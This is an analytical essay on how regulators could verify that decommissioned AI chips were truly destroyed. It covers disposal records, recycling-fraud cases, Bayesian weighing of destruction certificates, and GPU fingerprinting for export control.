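Suppose the company near Kuala Lumpur retires its whole server, with all eight chips inside, and a worker at the disposal firm's warehouse scans it in. According to The R2 Consultant, a compliance blog, intake records identify a device by its make, model, serial number and asset tag. If nobody has opened the server yet, the record would list only the server's details, not those of the eight chips.

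Technicians then remove the drives and wipe or shred them. If the rest of the server works, the firm can sell it whole. Otherwise, staff may pull out the valuable parts. Recycly's *Parts Harvesting / Demanufacturing*, a guide to disposal software, calls this parts harvesting and distinguishes it from demanufacturing, in which a firm takes the whole device apart, often to recycle the materials. The remains go to a shredder, perhaps at another company, and then to a smelter that recovers the metals.

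Firms differ in what they write down, so the records in this table are only plausible examples.

| Step | Who keeps the record | Number recorded | How a chip could leave the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickup | Owner and driver | Count of servers or pallets | Someone removes it before the truck arrives |
| Intake scan | Disposal firm | Server's serial number and asset tag | Nobody opens the server, so an empty slot goes unnoticed |
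| Data wiping | Technician | Each drive's serial number | The chip has no entry in this record |
| Testing | Technician | Server's number, sometimes each chip's | A worker marks a good chip as faulty and keeps it |
| Resale or parts recovery | Sales staff | Part number and buyer | The firm sells it lawfully, and the buyer diverts it |
| Shredding | Machine operator | Batch number and weight | Someone puts a dead board in its place |
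| Downstream recycler | Recycler | Weight | The recycler resells whole boards instead of shredding them |
| Certificate | Disposal firm | Numbers copied from earlier records | The firm copies the intake list, including items it sold |

Weight is a poor substitute for serial numbers on a certificate. A server with eight AI chips weighs about 130 kg, so a load of 20 servers weighs about 2,600 kg. If one chip and its board weigh 2 kg, removing them reduces the load's weight by less than 0.1%.

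### What the standards cover

Auditors can certify disposal firms against industry standards. A widely used one is R2v3, the current version of Responsible Recycling, which the nonprofit Sustainable Electronics Recycling International (SERI) publishes. Auditors certify different kinds of work separately under R2v3. According to the disposal company SK tes, IT asset disposition (ITAD) firms certify for data wiping and for testing and repair, while recyclers certify for recovering materials. A customer who sees "R2 certified" on a website still has to find out which kinds of work the auditors examined.

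R2v3's rules on destruction concern data storage, so they give an auditor no reason to ask what became of a processor. According to BitRaser, which sells data-wiping software, a firm that destroys storage media must verify the result through a process that demonstrates 100% effectiveness, and an independent auditor must review data security at least once a year. BitRaser also says that the firm's wiping records include the manufacturer, model, serial number and type of storage, and that SERI does not accept a simple spreadsheet. Chandna, also writing for BitRaser, lists the approved destruction methods by type of storage device. For example, a firm that incinerates magnetic tape must reduce it to ash.

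The records can also end before a board is destroyed. According to SERI's *Highlights Sheet 2021* (2021), a firm may stop tracking material once it reaches the first R2-certified company downstream. If the firm near Kuala Lumpur sent a board to a certified recycler in Penang, its own records could properly end there. The recycler would have its own duties, but an investigator starting from the first firm's certificate would have to visit the recycler to learn whether the board still existed.

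Two other certifications have different priorities. e-Stewards, founded by the Basel Action Network (BAN), an environmental group in Seattle, focuses on keeping hazardous electronics out of developing countries. NAID AAA, run by the trade association i-SIGMA, certifies companies that destroy confidential information, including paper files. Neither was designed to prove that a working processor no longer exists.

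For wiping, many firms follow guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), currently Chandramouli and Hibbard's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025). NIST describes sanitization as making access to the data "infeasible for a given level of effort", and the hardware can still work afterward. One approved technique, cryptographic erase, destroys the key to encrypted data and leaves the drive working. For most other techniques, the new edition refers readers to the engineering standard IEEE 2883, to National Security Agency specifications, or to a standard that their own organization has approved.

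The previous edition, by Kissel, Regenscheid and colleagues (2014), included a sample "Certificate of Sanitization". A firm could truthfully issue one for a drive it then sold.

AI chips hold little data that these rules protect, because their main memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off. A data-security officer therefore has much less reason to shred an accelerator than a drive. Erasing a chip's attestation key as a precaution would make a regulator's job harder, since the chip would still compute but could no longer attest its identity.

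### Lawful resale of the accelerator

A contract of the investment firm Morgan Stanley shows how destruction and resale normally fit together. Morgan Stanley hired a moving company to clear out two data centers in 2016. According to *In the Matter of Morgan Stanley Smith Barney LLC* (2022), a settled order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a disposal firm was supposed to wipe the equipment and resell it, with 60% to 70% of the proceeds going to Morgan Stanley. This worked for a short time, during which the disposal firm issued certificates only for the devices it destroyed and used a database to record the wiping of those it sold.

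A regulator who received only the certificates from such a contract would learn nothing about the equipment the firm sold. The fuller document, which the contract called a disposition report, would list every item and whether the firm returned, resold or destroyed it. If a firm collected 1,000 chips and reported 600 resold and 300 destroyed, the regulator could see that 100 were missing.

Waste law also favors resale. In Colorado, a used device sent for recycling becomes waste only when the recycler determines that it can't be resold, donated, repaired, refurbished or used for parts. In *United States v. Richter* (2015), the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit quoted state guidance that treats a computer chip taken from one machine to repair another as a product. An environmental regulator would welcome a recycler reusing an accelerator instead of shredding it.

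Export control officials would want to know who bought a resold chip. Avellar notes that foreign companies reselling AI chips remain liable under US export rules. A Malaysian disposal firm could therefore meet every waste and data standard, sell eight chips to a local buyer, and still break US law if the sale needed a license and the firm didn't have one.

### The server, the board and the processor

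"Destroyed" can refer to the server, a circuit board inside it, or the processor on that board. The server is the metal case and everything in it. Each AI chip sits on its own circuit board, which supplies power and connections. The processor is the silicon itself, packaged with its memory, and it holds the attestation key.

A certificate of destruction can be correct even when the processors survive. A firm can remove all eight boards from a server, crush the rest, and correctly list the server's serial number as destroyed. It can also remove a processor, shred the board underneath, and correctly list the board's serial number. The surviving processor could be mounted on another board and attest again under its old identity, or a forbidden buyer could run it offline.

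Removing chips from scrap boards is an established business. *Chip harvesting company sees promise in robotics* (Paben, 2023) describes a Texas company that does it with robots. Large AI processors are harder to reuse than most chips because they have thousands of tiny connections that must all survive removal and refitting. A certificate that gives only a board's number doesn't show that the processor was still attached when the board was shredded, though a regulator shouldn't assume that most processors were removed first.

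Even honest parties can record different numbers for the same item. In early 2017 Morgan Stanley hired the same moving company to retire 61 servers in New Jersey. The certificate it received covered the servers, although Morgan Stanley's rules required a separate entry for each of their 244 drives. It asked for a corrected version, but the new serial numbers didn't match its records because each drive carried several and the two companies had written down different ones. The drives no longer existed, so nobody could check their labels, and Morgan Stanley needed information from the manufacturers to match the numbers.

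The same confusion could easily arise with AI chips. An owner might record the server's serial number, a disposal firm the board's serial number, and a registry the fingerprint of the chip's cryptographic certificate. The manufacturer could use its production records to link all three, if the disposal firm had copied at least one correctly.

### What a used chip is worth

Even a broken AI chip can be worth a good deal. *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters story published by BNN Bloomberg, reports that about a dozen small companies in China repair advanced Nvidia chips. Two of them, in Shenzhen, said they mostly fixed H100s, which the US banned from sale to China in September 2022, before the chip launched. They also repaired A100s, some of which may have entered China lawfully before the ban.

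The Decoder's *Reuters says at least a dozen Shenzhen firms repair banned Nvidia H100* describes one company that repairs up to 500 Nvidia chips a month and has a test area with 256 servers, and another that repairs as many as 200 a month and charges about 10% of a chip's original price. Notebookcheck gives a top price of $2,800 per card.

At full capacity, those two companies would repair 8,400 chips a year. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had taken 466,000 chips by the end of 2025. At the Delta supercomputer's annual replacement rate of 0.45%, only about 2,100 of those would need replacing each year. Some of the chips in the workshops weren't smuggled, and some needed only minor repairs. But industry sources told Reuters that many H100s and A100s in China had run nonstop for years, so Delta's rate, which reflects gentler conditions, may be too low for them.

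An owner who pays $2,800 for a repair must expect it to raise the chip's value by at least that much. The metals in a scrapped board are worth far less. If they fetch $50, the repair price is 56 times the scrap value.

A repair workshop could also buy broken chips to fix and resell. The most it could pay for one and still break even is

V = s × P − c

where *s* is the chance that the repair succeeds, *P* is the resale price of a working chip and *c* is the cost of trying. With an assumed resale price of $10,000, a 50% chance of success and a cost of $2,800, the broken chip is worth $2,200, or 44 times its assumed scrap value. Buying it would be profitable whenever the chance of success exceeded about 28%. A failed chip is therefore not safe to ignore just because it failed. These reports establish that a market for repairs exists, but they don't connect any chip in it to a false certificate.

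The incentive to cheat is larger for working chips. Suppose a disposal firm receives 1,000 of them, each worth $10,000. Under a contract like Morgan Stanley's, it could sell them openly and keep $3 million to $4 million. If the owner had paid for destruction instead, a dishonest firm could issue a false certificate, sell the chips secretly and keep all $10 million plus the fee.

An honest owner who had those chips shredded would give up $6 million to $7 million. Some would do it anyway, for instance because a military customer's rules required it. But most owners would rather sell, so when a certificate covers a large batch of working, fairly new chips, the regulator should ask why the owner had them destroyed.

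### Recyclers that exported what they promised to recycle

To test the recycling industry, BAN hid 205 trackers in old printers and monitors and delivered the equipment to charity stores and recyclers around the United States, as its director describes in *The View from BAN* (Puckett, 2016). MIT Senseable City Lab, which worked with BAN, reports in *Tracking E-Waste Across the World* that 65 of the first 200 trackers went abroad, mostly to Asia.

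Resource Recycling, a trade publication, breaks down the total by recipient. Recycling companies received 149 of the devices, and 39% of those (about 58) ended up abroad. Goodwill charity stores received 46, and 15% of those (about seven) ended up abroad. All of the devices were broken and not worth repairing, and BAN left out laptops and phones, which resellers want more.

The overall export rate of 32.5% doesn't measure how often certificates are false, because some of the exports may have been legal and someone who drops off a broken printer doesn't normally get a certificate. The rate also varies with the place and with which exports are counted. In a later BAN study of more than 300 devices in the European Union, 3.5% went to developing countries, according to Resource Recycling, whereas the US figure counts exports to any country. Neither number can be applied directly to AI chips.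 The trackers do show that a recycler's public promises can be unreliable evidence of where equipment goes. Further results that BAN released in 2017 included 16 more exports involving seven companies, most of which claimed never to allow exports, as YubaNet (2017) reported.

The trackers also led to a criminal case. Total Reclaim, the largest electronics recycler in the Pacific Northwest, had promised customers not to export their waste to developing countries. According to the Department of Justice's *Owners of Northwest's Largest Electronics Recycling Firm Sentenced to Prison*, the company's owners had at least 8.3 million pounds of mercury-containing monitors shipped to Hong Kong between 2008 and 2015. They falsified documents to deceive customers and auditors, and stored the monitors in an undisclosed building before shipping them. After BAN confronted them with its findings, they altered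 hundreds of shipping records. In 2019 a judge sentenced each owner to 28 months in prison.

The American Ceramic Society notes that Total Reclaim had been a longtime e-Stewards partner, so BAN had used its trackers to catch a member of its own certification program. Disposing of the monitors properly would have cost about $2.6 million, or 31 cents a pound, so the firm saved less than $5 on a 15-pound monitor. A disposal firm that secretly sold a $10,000 AI chip would gain roughly 2,000 times as much.

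Executive Recycling, a Colorado company, promised customers that it would recycle their electronics in the United States, but over four years it sold 142,917 cathode-ray tubes, the leaded glass tubes in old screens, to its five largest overseas brokers. A jury convicted two executives of fraud and smuggling. In 2013 a judge sentenced the chief executive, Brandon Richter, to 30 months in prison and fined the company $4.5 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Executive Recycling Company And Executives Sentenced For Fraud And International Environmental Crimes* (2013).

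In 2015 the Tenth Circuit reversed the two men's fraud and smuggling convictions. It found the evidence of fraud sufficient, but ruled that the trial judge should not have let a state official testify that a tube reused in another monitor was waste without explaining why. The court upheld Richter's conviction for obstructing justice. Investigators had asked him for shipping records, and he gave them only a handful, one of which had been altered. Both men later pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud. *Notorious '60 Minutes' e-scrap executives re-sentenced* (Staub, 2017) gives their final sentences as 22 months for Richter and six for his vice president.

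The dispute about reused tubes also matters for chips, because a firm accused of selling an accelerator it had promised to destroy might argue that the accelerator still worked and was never waste. That argument could defeat a charge under waste law, but it would not defeat a charge under export law or excuse a false certificate.

In another fraud, which lasted from 2005 to 2016, the owner of Intercon Solutions, which claimed to recycle electronics for companies and governments, had thousands of tons of waste landfilled or resold, according to the Department of Justice's *Recycling Executive Sentenced to 3 Years in Prison* (2019). A grand jury accused a different recycler of issuing recycling certificates for leaded glass that he had only stored. Prosecutors dropped those counts when he agreed to plead guilty to a tax charge, Resource Recycling (2022) reported, so no court decided whether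 the certificates were false.

In each of these cases, the firms deceived customers who wanted their equipment recycled and had paid for it. An owner diverting AI chips would want the false certificate and would have no reason to complain about the firm that supplied it. This makes fraud harder to discover than it was at Total Reclaim, where a suspicious customer could at least have asked questions.

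### How Morgan Stanley lost its drives

Early in Morgan Stanley's 2016 project, the moving company stopped using the disposal firm and began selling unwiped equipment to another buyer that Morgan Stanley had never vetted. In all, it sold about 4,900 devices. Many contained no data, but some held unencrypted customer information.

The buyer issued "certificates of indemnification", in which it stated only that it had taken possession of the devices and accepted the risk of losing them. The moving company emailed these to Morgan Stanley and called them certificates of destruction. Nobody at Morgan Stanley read them, so nobody there saw from the buyer's logo and wording that an unknown company had the drives and hadn't claimed to have destroyed anything. Morgan Stanley also had direct access to the first disposal firm's tracking database, but nobody was monitoring it when the entries stopped.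 Morgan Stanley kept paying the moving company for wiping that never took place.

In October 2017, nearly a year after the project ended, an IT consultant in Oklahoma emailed Morgan Stanley that he had bought some of its drives in an online auction and could read the data. The SEC's *Morgan Stanley Smith Barney to Pay $35 Million for Extensive Failures* (2022) reports that the firm had still not recovered the vast majority of the devices. The firm settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The OCC (2020), the federal office that supervises national banks, had already fined two affiliated banks $60 million over the same project.

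Those penalties concerned customer data. If the auctioned items had been accelerators with no data on them, the buyer in Oklahoma would have had nothing to report.

The evidence for backup tapes is more mixed. The first disposal firm shredded about 32,000 of them in 2015 and issued certificates, and the SEC did not dispute that it destroyed them. But the certificates omitted the method, the firm took longer than the 24 hours that Morgan Stanley's rules allowed, and nobody inspected a random sample afterward. For another 8,000 tapes, the only evidence of destruction is an email written about 18 months later, in which the unvetted buyer said it had sent them for incineration and gave a different lot number. Those tapes may well have been incinerated, but a regulator with the same quality of evidence about 8,000 AI chips would have no good way to decide whether they had been destroyed.

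### What would make a certificate strong

A strong certificate would start with proof that the right chips arrived. When the server from Kuala Lumpur reached the disposal firm, staff would connect it and have all eight chips attest, while landmark servers checked that the chips were near the firm's building. This would catch an owner who had removed the chips before pickup and sent an empty server.

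For chips that don't start, the firm would have to rely on physical markings, as a manufacturer would with dead warranty returns. An owner could exploit this by buying other dead chips, putting copied labels on them, and sending those instead. The registry could compare each claim with the chip's earlier reports. If a chip ran without errors until its last day and then arrived dead, the owner should have to explain what happened.

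The next step is to prevent a swap between the test and the shredder. If staff test the chips in the morning and destroy them that afternoon in front of a witness, a smuggler has only a few hours to swap them and has to deceive someone who is watching. A witness who arrives for the shredding sees only that some boards went into a machine. According to Avellar, prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that the defendants had already shipped equipment to China and showed inspectors non-working replica servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers instead. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm. The witness should therefore watch the chips sign during the test, stay with them until they are shredded, and check the identity of everyone involved.

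The certificate should list the server, board and processor numbers together and state what happened to each. "Processor removed and crushed, board shredded, server case resold" would be much harder to misunderstand than "one server destroyed". The certificate should also give the time, place and method, and the names of the operator and the witness.

Keeping the remains would allow a second check months later. Disposal firms grind drives into small fragments to make the data unrecoverable, but export control needs processor pieces large enough to count and identify. For AI chips, the firm could remove each processor, crack the silicon into a few large pieces and seal them in a numbered bag. An H100's silicon measures about 814 square millimeters, so the pieces in eight bags should add up to about 6,500 square millimeters. Someone could still fill the bags with broken H100s from a repair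 shop, so the remains are useful mainly in combination with the signed replies and a witness.

An owner or disposal firm that hires the witness to a chip's destruction can choose somebody who won't ask difficult questions. Avellar discusses auditors whom BIS would accredit, though no such system exists yet. In a hypothetical version for disposal, owners would pay the registry a fee for each chip, and the registry would choose the witness at random from the accredited list shortly before the appointment. The owner could still bribe the witness, but would have little time to arrange it.

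The disposal firm should send its certificate straight to the registry, because an owner who forwards a certificate could relabel or forge it. Morgan Stanley received its documents from a moving company that had relabeled them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a registry that would track advanced chips from fabrication to destruction, with producers, sellers and resellers reporting each transfer. Disposal firms would need to report as well, or the record would end with the last sale.

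These measures would cost little per chip for large batches. If a witness and travel cost $2,000 a day and the firm can test and destroy 200 chips a day, the cost is $10 a chip. An owner with one dead chip would have to pay the full $2,000, which few would accept. A disposal firm could instead collect dead chips from many owners and destroy them on one day every three months. But someone could swap the chips while they sat in the storeroom, and the witness could not test those that don't start to confirm that they were the ones the owners had handed in.

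## Combining timeouts, filings and certificates

An investigator looking into a chip that has stopped attesting may have the checker's log of missed replies, the owner's decommissioning filing and a disposal firm's certificate of destruction. The chip may also start replying again months later. No regulator yet collects all of this evidence, so the table below assumes a hypothetical registry that does and lists the evidence to expect under each explanation.

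| Explanation | Pattern of silence | Filing before the silence | Certificate of destruction | Later return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrapped | One chip after a fault, or an old batch on a planned date | "Scrapped", except after a sudden failure | Usually | Never |
| Powered off or stored | Often a server or rack at a time | "Stored", with a return date | None | Yes, near the return date |
| Moved to an air-gapped site | A whole batch on a planned date | "Moved to an air-gapped site" | None | No, unless the owner reconnects it |
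| Diverted | Whatever the smuggler arranges | Any of the above, or nothing | None, or a false one | No, unless someone connects it by mistake |

Innocent explanations lead to fairly definite predictions, but almost any evidence fits diversion. A smuggler can choose when the chip stops replying and which documents to arrange, and will probably copy whichever innocent explanation is hardest to check. An investigator therefore learns more by comparing how often the same evidence turns up among diverted chips and among other chips.

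### Weighing a certificate with Bayes' rule

The likelihood ratio measures exactly that, and Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, shows how far it should change an investigator's mind. The rule is simplest when written with odds, which compare the chances of two explanations:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The numbers in this example are invented. Of 2,000 silent chips, owners have scrapped 1,000, stored 600 and moved 300 to air-gapped sites, and smugglers have diverted the other 100. Disposal firms have issued certificates for 90% of the scrapped chips and for none of the stored or air-gapped ones. Smugglers have obtained false certificates for 10% of the diverted chips.

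Before the investigator looks for a certificate, the odds that a chip was scrapped rather than diverted are 1,000 to 100, or 10 to 1. A scrapped chip is nine times as likely as a diverted one to have a certificate (90% against 10%), so finding one multiplies the odds by nine, to 90 to 1. This matches the counts of chips with certificates, which are 900 scrapped and 10 diverted.

Of the 910 certified chips, 10 (1.1%) are diverted. Of the 1,090 uncertified chips, 100 are scrapped, 600 are stored, 300 are air-gapped and 90 (8.3%) are diverted. An investigator would sensibly start with the uncertified chips.

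Now suppose that smugglers obtain false certificates for 90% of the diverted chips. Scrapped and diverted chips are then equally likely to have one, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The odds that a chip was scrapped rather than diverted stay at 10 to 1 whether or not the investigator finds a certificate. Diversion is also now more common among certified chips (90 of 990, or 9.1%) than among uncertified ones (10 of 1,010, or 1.0%).

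| Diverted chips with a false certificate | Likelihood ratio of a certificate, scrapped against diverted | Diverted share of certified chips | Diverted share of uncertified chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Unlimited | 0% | 9.1% |
| 10% | 9 | 1.1% | 8.3% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 5.3% | 4.8% |
| 90% | 1 | 9.1% | 1.0% |

When smugglers certify 50% of their chips, certified chips are slightly more likely to be diverted than uncertified ones, even though a certificate makes "scrapped" more likely relative to "diverted". In this example, a certificate also rules out storage and air-gapped sites, so the 900 innocent chips in those places are all uncertified. Certified and uncertified chips are equally likely to be diverted when smugglers certify about 47% of their chips, because that is also the share of innocent chips with certificates (900 of 1,900).

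The difference matters if officials have time to check only some of the 2,000 chips in person, say 200. If they choose at random, they should find about 10 diverted chips. If they check only uncertified chips and smugglers rarely buy certificates, they should find 16 or 17. But if smugglers have started buying certificates for 90% of their chips and the officials, not having noticed, still check only uncertified ones, they will find about two. If they instead check 100 certified and 100 uncertified chips, they would find nine or ten in either case, which is a good reason not to exempt certified chips from inspection.

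The officials would have trouble noticing the switch, because they can estimate how often smugglers buy false certificates only from the diverted chips they catch. If they inspect only uncertified chips, every diverted chip they catch will lack a certificate, and it will look as if smugglers never buy false ones.

The example also assumes that officials know how many of the silent chips were diverted, in this case 5%. In the earlier example of a 100,000-chip fleet, the share was about 1.1%. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* estimates that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents were alleged to be diverted or missing by the end of 2025, but nobody knows how many of those chips had ever attested.

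### Two documents from one owner

Multiplying the likelihood ratios of a filing and a certificate can overstate the evidence that a chip was scrapped. Suppose that, in the original version of the example, owners also filed "scrapped" in advance for 90% of the scrapped chips and 10% of the diverted ones. The filing then has a likelihood ratio of 9, like the certificate. Multiplying the two gives 81, which would raise the odds that a chip was scrapped from 10:1 to 810:1.

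This is correct only if the two documents are independent, meaning that among diverted chips, those with a false filing are no more likely than the rest to have a false certificate. Only one of the 100 diverted chips would then have both. But a smuggler who files "scrapped" knows that the registry will ask for a certificate next, and will therefore buy one. The correct calculation for diverted chips is

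P(filing and certificate) = P(filing) × P(certificate, given the filing)

If smugglers buy a certificate for every chip they falsely report as scrapped, the probability that such a chip has a certificate is 100% instead of 10%, and ten diverted chips have both documents. If honest owners' paperwork goes missing at random, 810 scrapped chips have both (90% of 90%). The odds that a chip with both documents was scrapped are then 810 to 10, or 81 to 1, slightly worse than the 90 to 1 from the certificate alone. The filing adds no evidence of scrapping because the same person arranged both documents for the same purpose.

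In this version of the example, a chip with incomplete paperwork is less likely to have been smuggled than one with complete paperwork. For 90 chips, honest owners filed "scrapped" but lost or never received the certificate, while no smuggler has filed "scrapped" without one. A regulator couldn't rely on this for long, since smugglers would soon start leaving documents out.

More documents from the owner would have the same weakness. The Chip Security Act would accept companies' sworn statements as one way to verify location, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). An owner who had filed a false report and paid for a false certificate would probably sign a false statement too. The threat of a perjury charge might deter some people, but a smuggler who has already committed a more serious crime has less reason to fear one.

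Errors in the certificates for different chips can also be correlated. Suppose ten disposal firms each issued 91 of the 910 certificates. If each firm issued one of the ten false ones, 1.1% of the chips certified by any firm are diverted. If one corrupt firm issued all ten, 11% of the chips it certified are diverted, and none of those certified by the other firms are. An investigator who finds one false certificate should therefore recheck the rest of that firm's certificates before those of other firms.

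Evidence is closer to independent when it comes from someone the owner didn't choose and couldn't brief. Examples are the manufacturer's record of a returned board and a count by a randomly assigned inspector. Avellar rates the effectiveness of checking export documents as low and that of on-site inspections as high. But inspections can still fail if they mainly confirm what the owner has declared. The International Atomic Energy Agency's early approach relied heavily on mechanical inspections of facilities. According to Avellar, this contributed to the agency's failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program. The agency later began considering a wider range of information about each country.

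### When a destroyed chip replies

A later reply from the chip is evidence that the owner can't fabricate. If the owner reported the chip as stored, a reply by the return date supports that report, and a missing reply makes diversion more likely. Suppose smugglers reported 20 of the diverted chips as stored, so 620 chips have storage filings, of which 3% are diverted. If 95% of the genuinely stored chips reply by the return date and none of the diverted ones do, 30 stored chips and 20 diverted ones are overdue. Diverted chips are then 40% of the overdue chips, compared with 3% of all chips with storage filings.

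If a chip listed as destroyed signs a fresh challenge after the date on its certificate, the certificate is wrong. Continued silence doesn't help the investigator distinguish a destroyed chip from a diverted one as long as diverted chips stay offline, because silence is then equally likely in both cases (a likelihood ratio of 1).

Some smugglers or their customers might carelessly let a diverted chip reply. If each diverted chip had a 2% chance per year of replying by accident, about 18% would be exposed within ten years. Of the ten diverted chips with certificates in the original example, about eight would still be silent. Over the decade, the diverted share of silent, certified chips would fall only from 1.1% to 0.9%.

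A registry would have to keep the identities of chips reported as destroyed to recognize one that later replied. If it deleted an entry when the destruction certificate arrived, a later reply would look like one from an unknown chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a registry that would follow each chip from fabrication to destruction, and compares it to the accounting that governments use for nuclear material. IAPS lists finding stolen or missing chips that are in use as one purpose of location verification, and a watchlist would extend this to chips that were supposedly destroyed.

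If a chip replies after being certified as destroyed, the cause may be a clerical error rather than a diversion. If disposal firms copied the wrong serial number onto 1% of the 900 honest certificates, nine chips on the destroyed list could still be replying from their owners' racks. Careless smugglers would account for only about 0.2 replies a year (2% of ten chips), so most of the false certificates exposed this way would be clerical errors. The investigator can usually tell the two apart by where the reply comes from, because a chip that replies from its registered site at its usual speed has probably never left.

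The test is also unavailable for many of the chips that smugglers have favored. Hopper chips cannot attest through Nvidia's tool, so the test could not expose a false certificate for an H100.

### Stolen keys and hardware fingerprints

All of this assumes that only the chip can sign with its key. Tee and Happel question that assumption in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026). Nvidia stores the attestation keys as part of Confidential Compute, its system for protecting data while a chip processes it. Tee and Happel say Nvidia did not design that system to withstand advanced attacks by someone who physically holds the chip, and suggest that an attacker might extract the key with laboratory tools such as focused ion beams or laser scanning microscopes.

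An extracted key would undermine the evidence in two ways. Another device at the original site could keep replying under the chip's identity, so someone could move the chip without it appearing to go silent. Or someone could extract the key before a disposal firm shredded the chip and use the key afterward, making a true certificate look false. A reply under the identity of a chip certified as destroyed therefore shows either that the certificate is wrong or that someone has the key.

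Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by tiny manufacturing differences. Their program makes the chip's processing units race to increase a shared counter. Each unit records the counter value it reads, and these values depend partly on physical differences between chips. The full set of values is the chip's fingerprint.

A single fingerprint would be easy to record and replay, so the program takes a random number, called a seed, that changes which parts of the chip are used and how long they wait. Before selling a chip, the manufacturer would record its fingerprints for many seeds. A checker would later send one of these seeds to the chip, compare the response with the recorded fingerprint, and never use that seed again.

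A test on 24 rented Nvidia H200s ran each of two seeds ten times per chip, for 480 runs in all. Eight of every ten runs served as the recorded fingerprints, and the other two were matched against them. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%). Taking the better match from two runs identified the right chip every time (95% confidence interval 98.5% to 100%).

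These results are promising, but they come from only 24 chips. A registry might have to distinguish 100,000, and some of those would probably resemble each other more closely than any of the 24 did. Tee and Happel also have not yet established whether fingerprints remain stable after transport, after switching the power off and on, or at different temperatures. A chip that returns after months without attesting has probably been through these conditions. A matching fingerprint would be useful evidence of its identity, but a mismatch might only mean that the same chip's fingerprint had changed.

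Recording enough fingerprints for one year of daily checks would occupy a chip for about 2.4 hours, assuming eight runs of about 2.9 seconds for each of 365 seeds. Chips sold before the manufacturer started recording would have no fingerprints to compare against.

Uncertainty about how long each run takes also makes it harder to confirm location. If the run time varied by 1%, or 29 ms, the checker's estimate of the chip's maximum distance could be off by 2,900 km, which is more than the distance from Kuala Lumpur to Hong Kong (about 2,500 km). Tee and Happel warn that an attacker might also run the program faster, for instance by overclocking the chip, and use the time saved to hide a move.

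*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes a different technique, which uses small rounding differences in a chip's arithmetic to identify its model, but not the individual chip. It could expose an owner who replaced an H200 with an older model, but not one who replaced it with another H200.

Neither technique helps while a chip is silent, because the chip has to run a program and return the result.

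### Fishing vessels that switch off their signals

The Bayesian example used invented probabilities because nobody has published data on AI chips that stopped attesting and whose fates are known. Fisheries researchers have come closer to such a dataset with ships. Many fishing vessels carry an automatic identification system (AIS), a radio device that broadcasts their identity and position so that other ships can avoid them. Crews can switch it off, but a gap in the record can also have a technical cause.

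Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022), in *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, tried to separate the two using AIS data from 2017 to 2019, which included more than 3.7 billion messages from fishing vessels. They first discarded gaps they couldn't classify with confidence. They left out waters within 50 nautical miles of shore, where crowded radio traffic causes interference and ships move from land-based to satellite reception. They also left out areas where satellites typically received ten or fewer positions per vessel per day, and gaps shorter than 12 hours, which can occur when few satellites are overhead.

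They then classified a gap as intentional if the vessel had sent enough position messages in the 12 hours before it, using a threshold of 14. A device that was working well until it suddenly stopped is more likely to have been switched off than one whose signal was already patchy.

The researchers tested this rule on a separate set of gaps that a satellite company had labeled. 86% of the gaps it flagged were intentional, and it wrongly flagged 3.72% of the unintentional ones. The rule scored 0.739 overall on a scale that gives more weight to avoiding false alarms than to catching every case, which implies that it caught a little under half of the intentional gaps. The researchers had deliberately accepted missing many cases to make fewer false accusations.

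The rule flagged 55,368 suspected switch-offs by 5,269 vessels across all the data. These hid up to 6% of fishing vessel activity in the study area, or more than 4.9 million hours. Counting at most two weeks of each gap lowers the share to 3.2%.

The 86% figure would not hold in a population with a different base rate. If the rule catches about 47% of intentional gaps and wrongly flags 3.72% of the others, a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 13. For 86% of flags to be right, roughly a third of the gaps in the test set must have been intentional. If only 1% had been, the same rule would have been right about one flag in nine. A chip regulator who borrowed a rule from another country or another owner's fleet could similarly misjudge how often its flags are right.

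An intentional gap could still be lawful. To find out why crews switched off their devices, Welch and colleagues compared places with suspected switch-offs to places where vessels fished with their devices on. The strongest predictor overall was the presence of refrigerated cargo ships, which collect catches at sea and can help launder illegal fish. Switch-offs were also common just outside the 200-nautical-mile limit of national waters. The crew of one vessel, the *Oyang 77*, disabled its device nine times near Argentina's waters before the coast guard caught the vessel and charged it with fishing there illegally.

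But tuna vessels tended to switch off AIS near pirates, and trawlers tended to do so in rich fishing grounds, probably to hide the grounds from competitors. The US trawlers that disappeared from AIS off Alaska were still visible to their government through a separate monitoring system. Because AIS rules vary by region, flag and vessel size, the researchers could not say which switch-offs were illegal.

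A similar rule for chips could discard gaps that coincide with network faults and flag chips that replied reliably until they stopped. A chip regulator could also compare silent chips with those at similar sites that kept replying, to see whether certain resellers or customers appear more often among the silent chips. But the regulator would first need a few hundred cases where the cause was known, and would have to collect them by inspecting chips in person.

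Ships are also easier to study because their signals resume. Welch and colleagues could see where each gap began and ended, but a diverted chip may never respond again, so their method is more useful for interpreting temporary gaps than permanent ones.

### Pairs that remain inseparable

Better estimates would help regulators choose which chips to inspect, but three pairs of explanations can still leave identical remote evidence.

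A scrapped chip and a diverted chip that stays offline both stop replying permanently, and both can have an advance filing and a destruction certificate. The investigator can reduce false certificates by requiring signed replies from the chip at the disposal firm and a witness at the shredder, but both steps have to happen on the day of disposal. If they didn't, no remote check years later can recover the missing evidence, and an investigator would have to find the chip or fragments that can be convincingly linked to it.

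A stored chip and a diverted chip in transit are both intact and unpowered, so neither can answer a challenge or draw electricity that a meter could detect. An owner can file "stored" for either. An honest owner could prove that a chip is in storage by installing it and letting it reply, but does not have to do so before the return date unless the registry requires it.

An investigator who waits can eventually tell some of these chips apart, because a spare may return to service. A diverted chip is in transit only briefly. If the journey takes a month, a chip that has been silent for six months is probably no longer in transit, but it may be running offline in a forbidden data center. If its owner then changes the filing to "scrapped" and buys a certificate, the investigator must again work out whether the chip was scrapped or was diverted and is staying offline.

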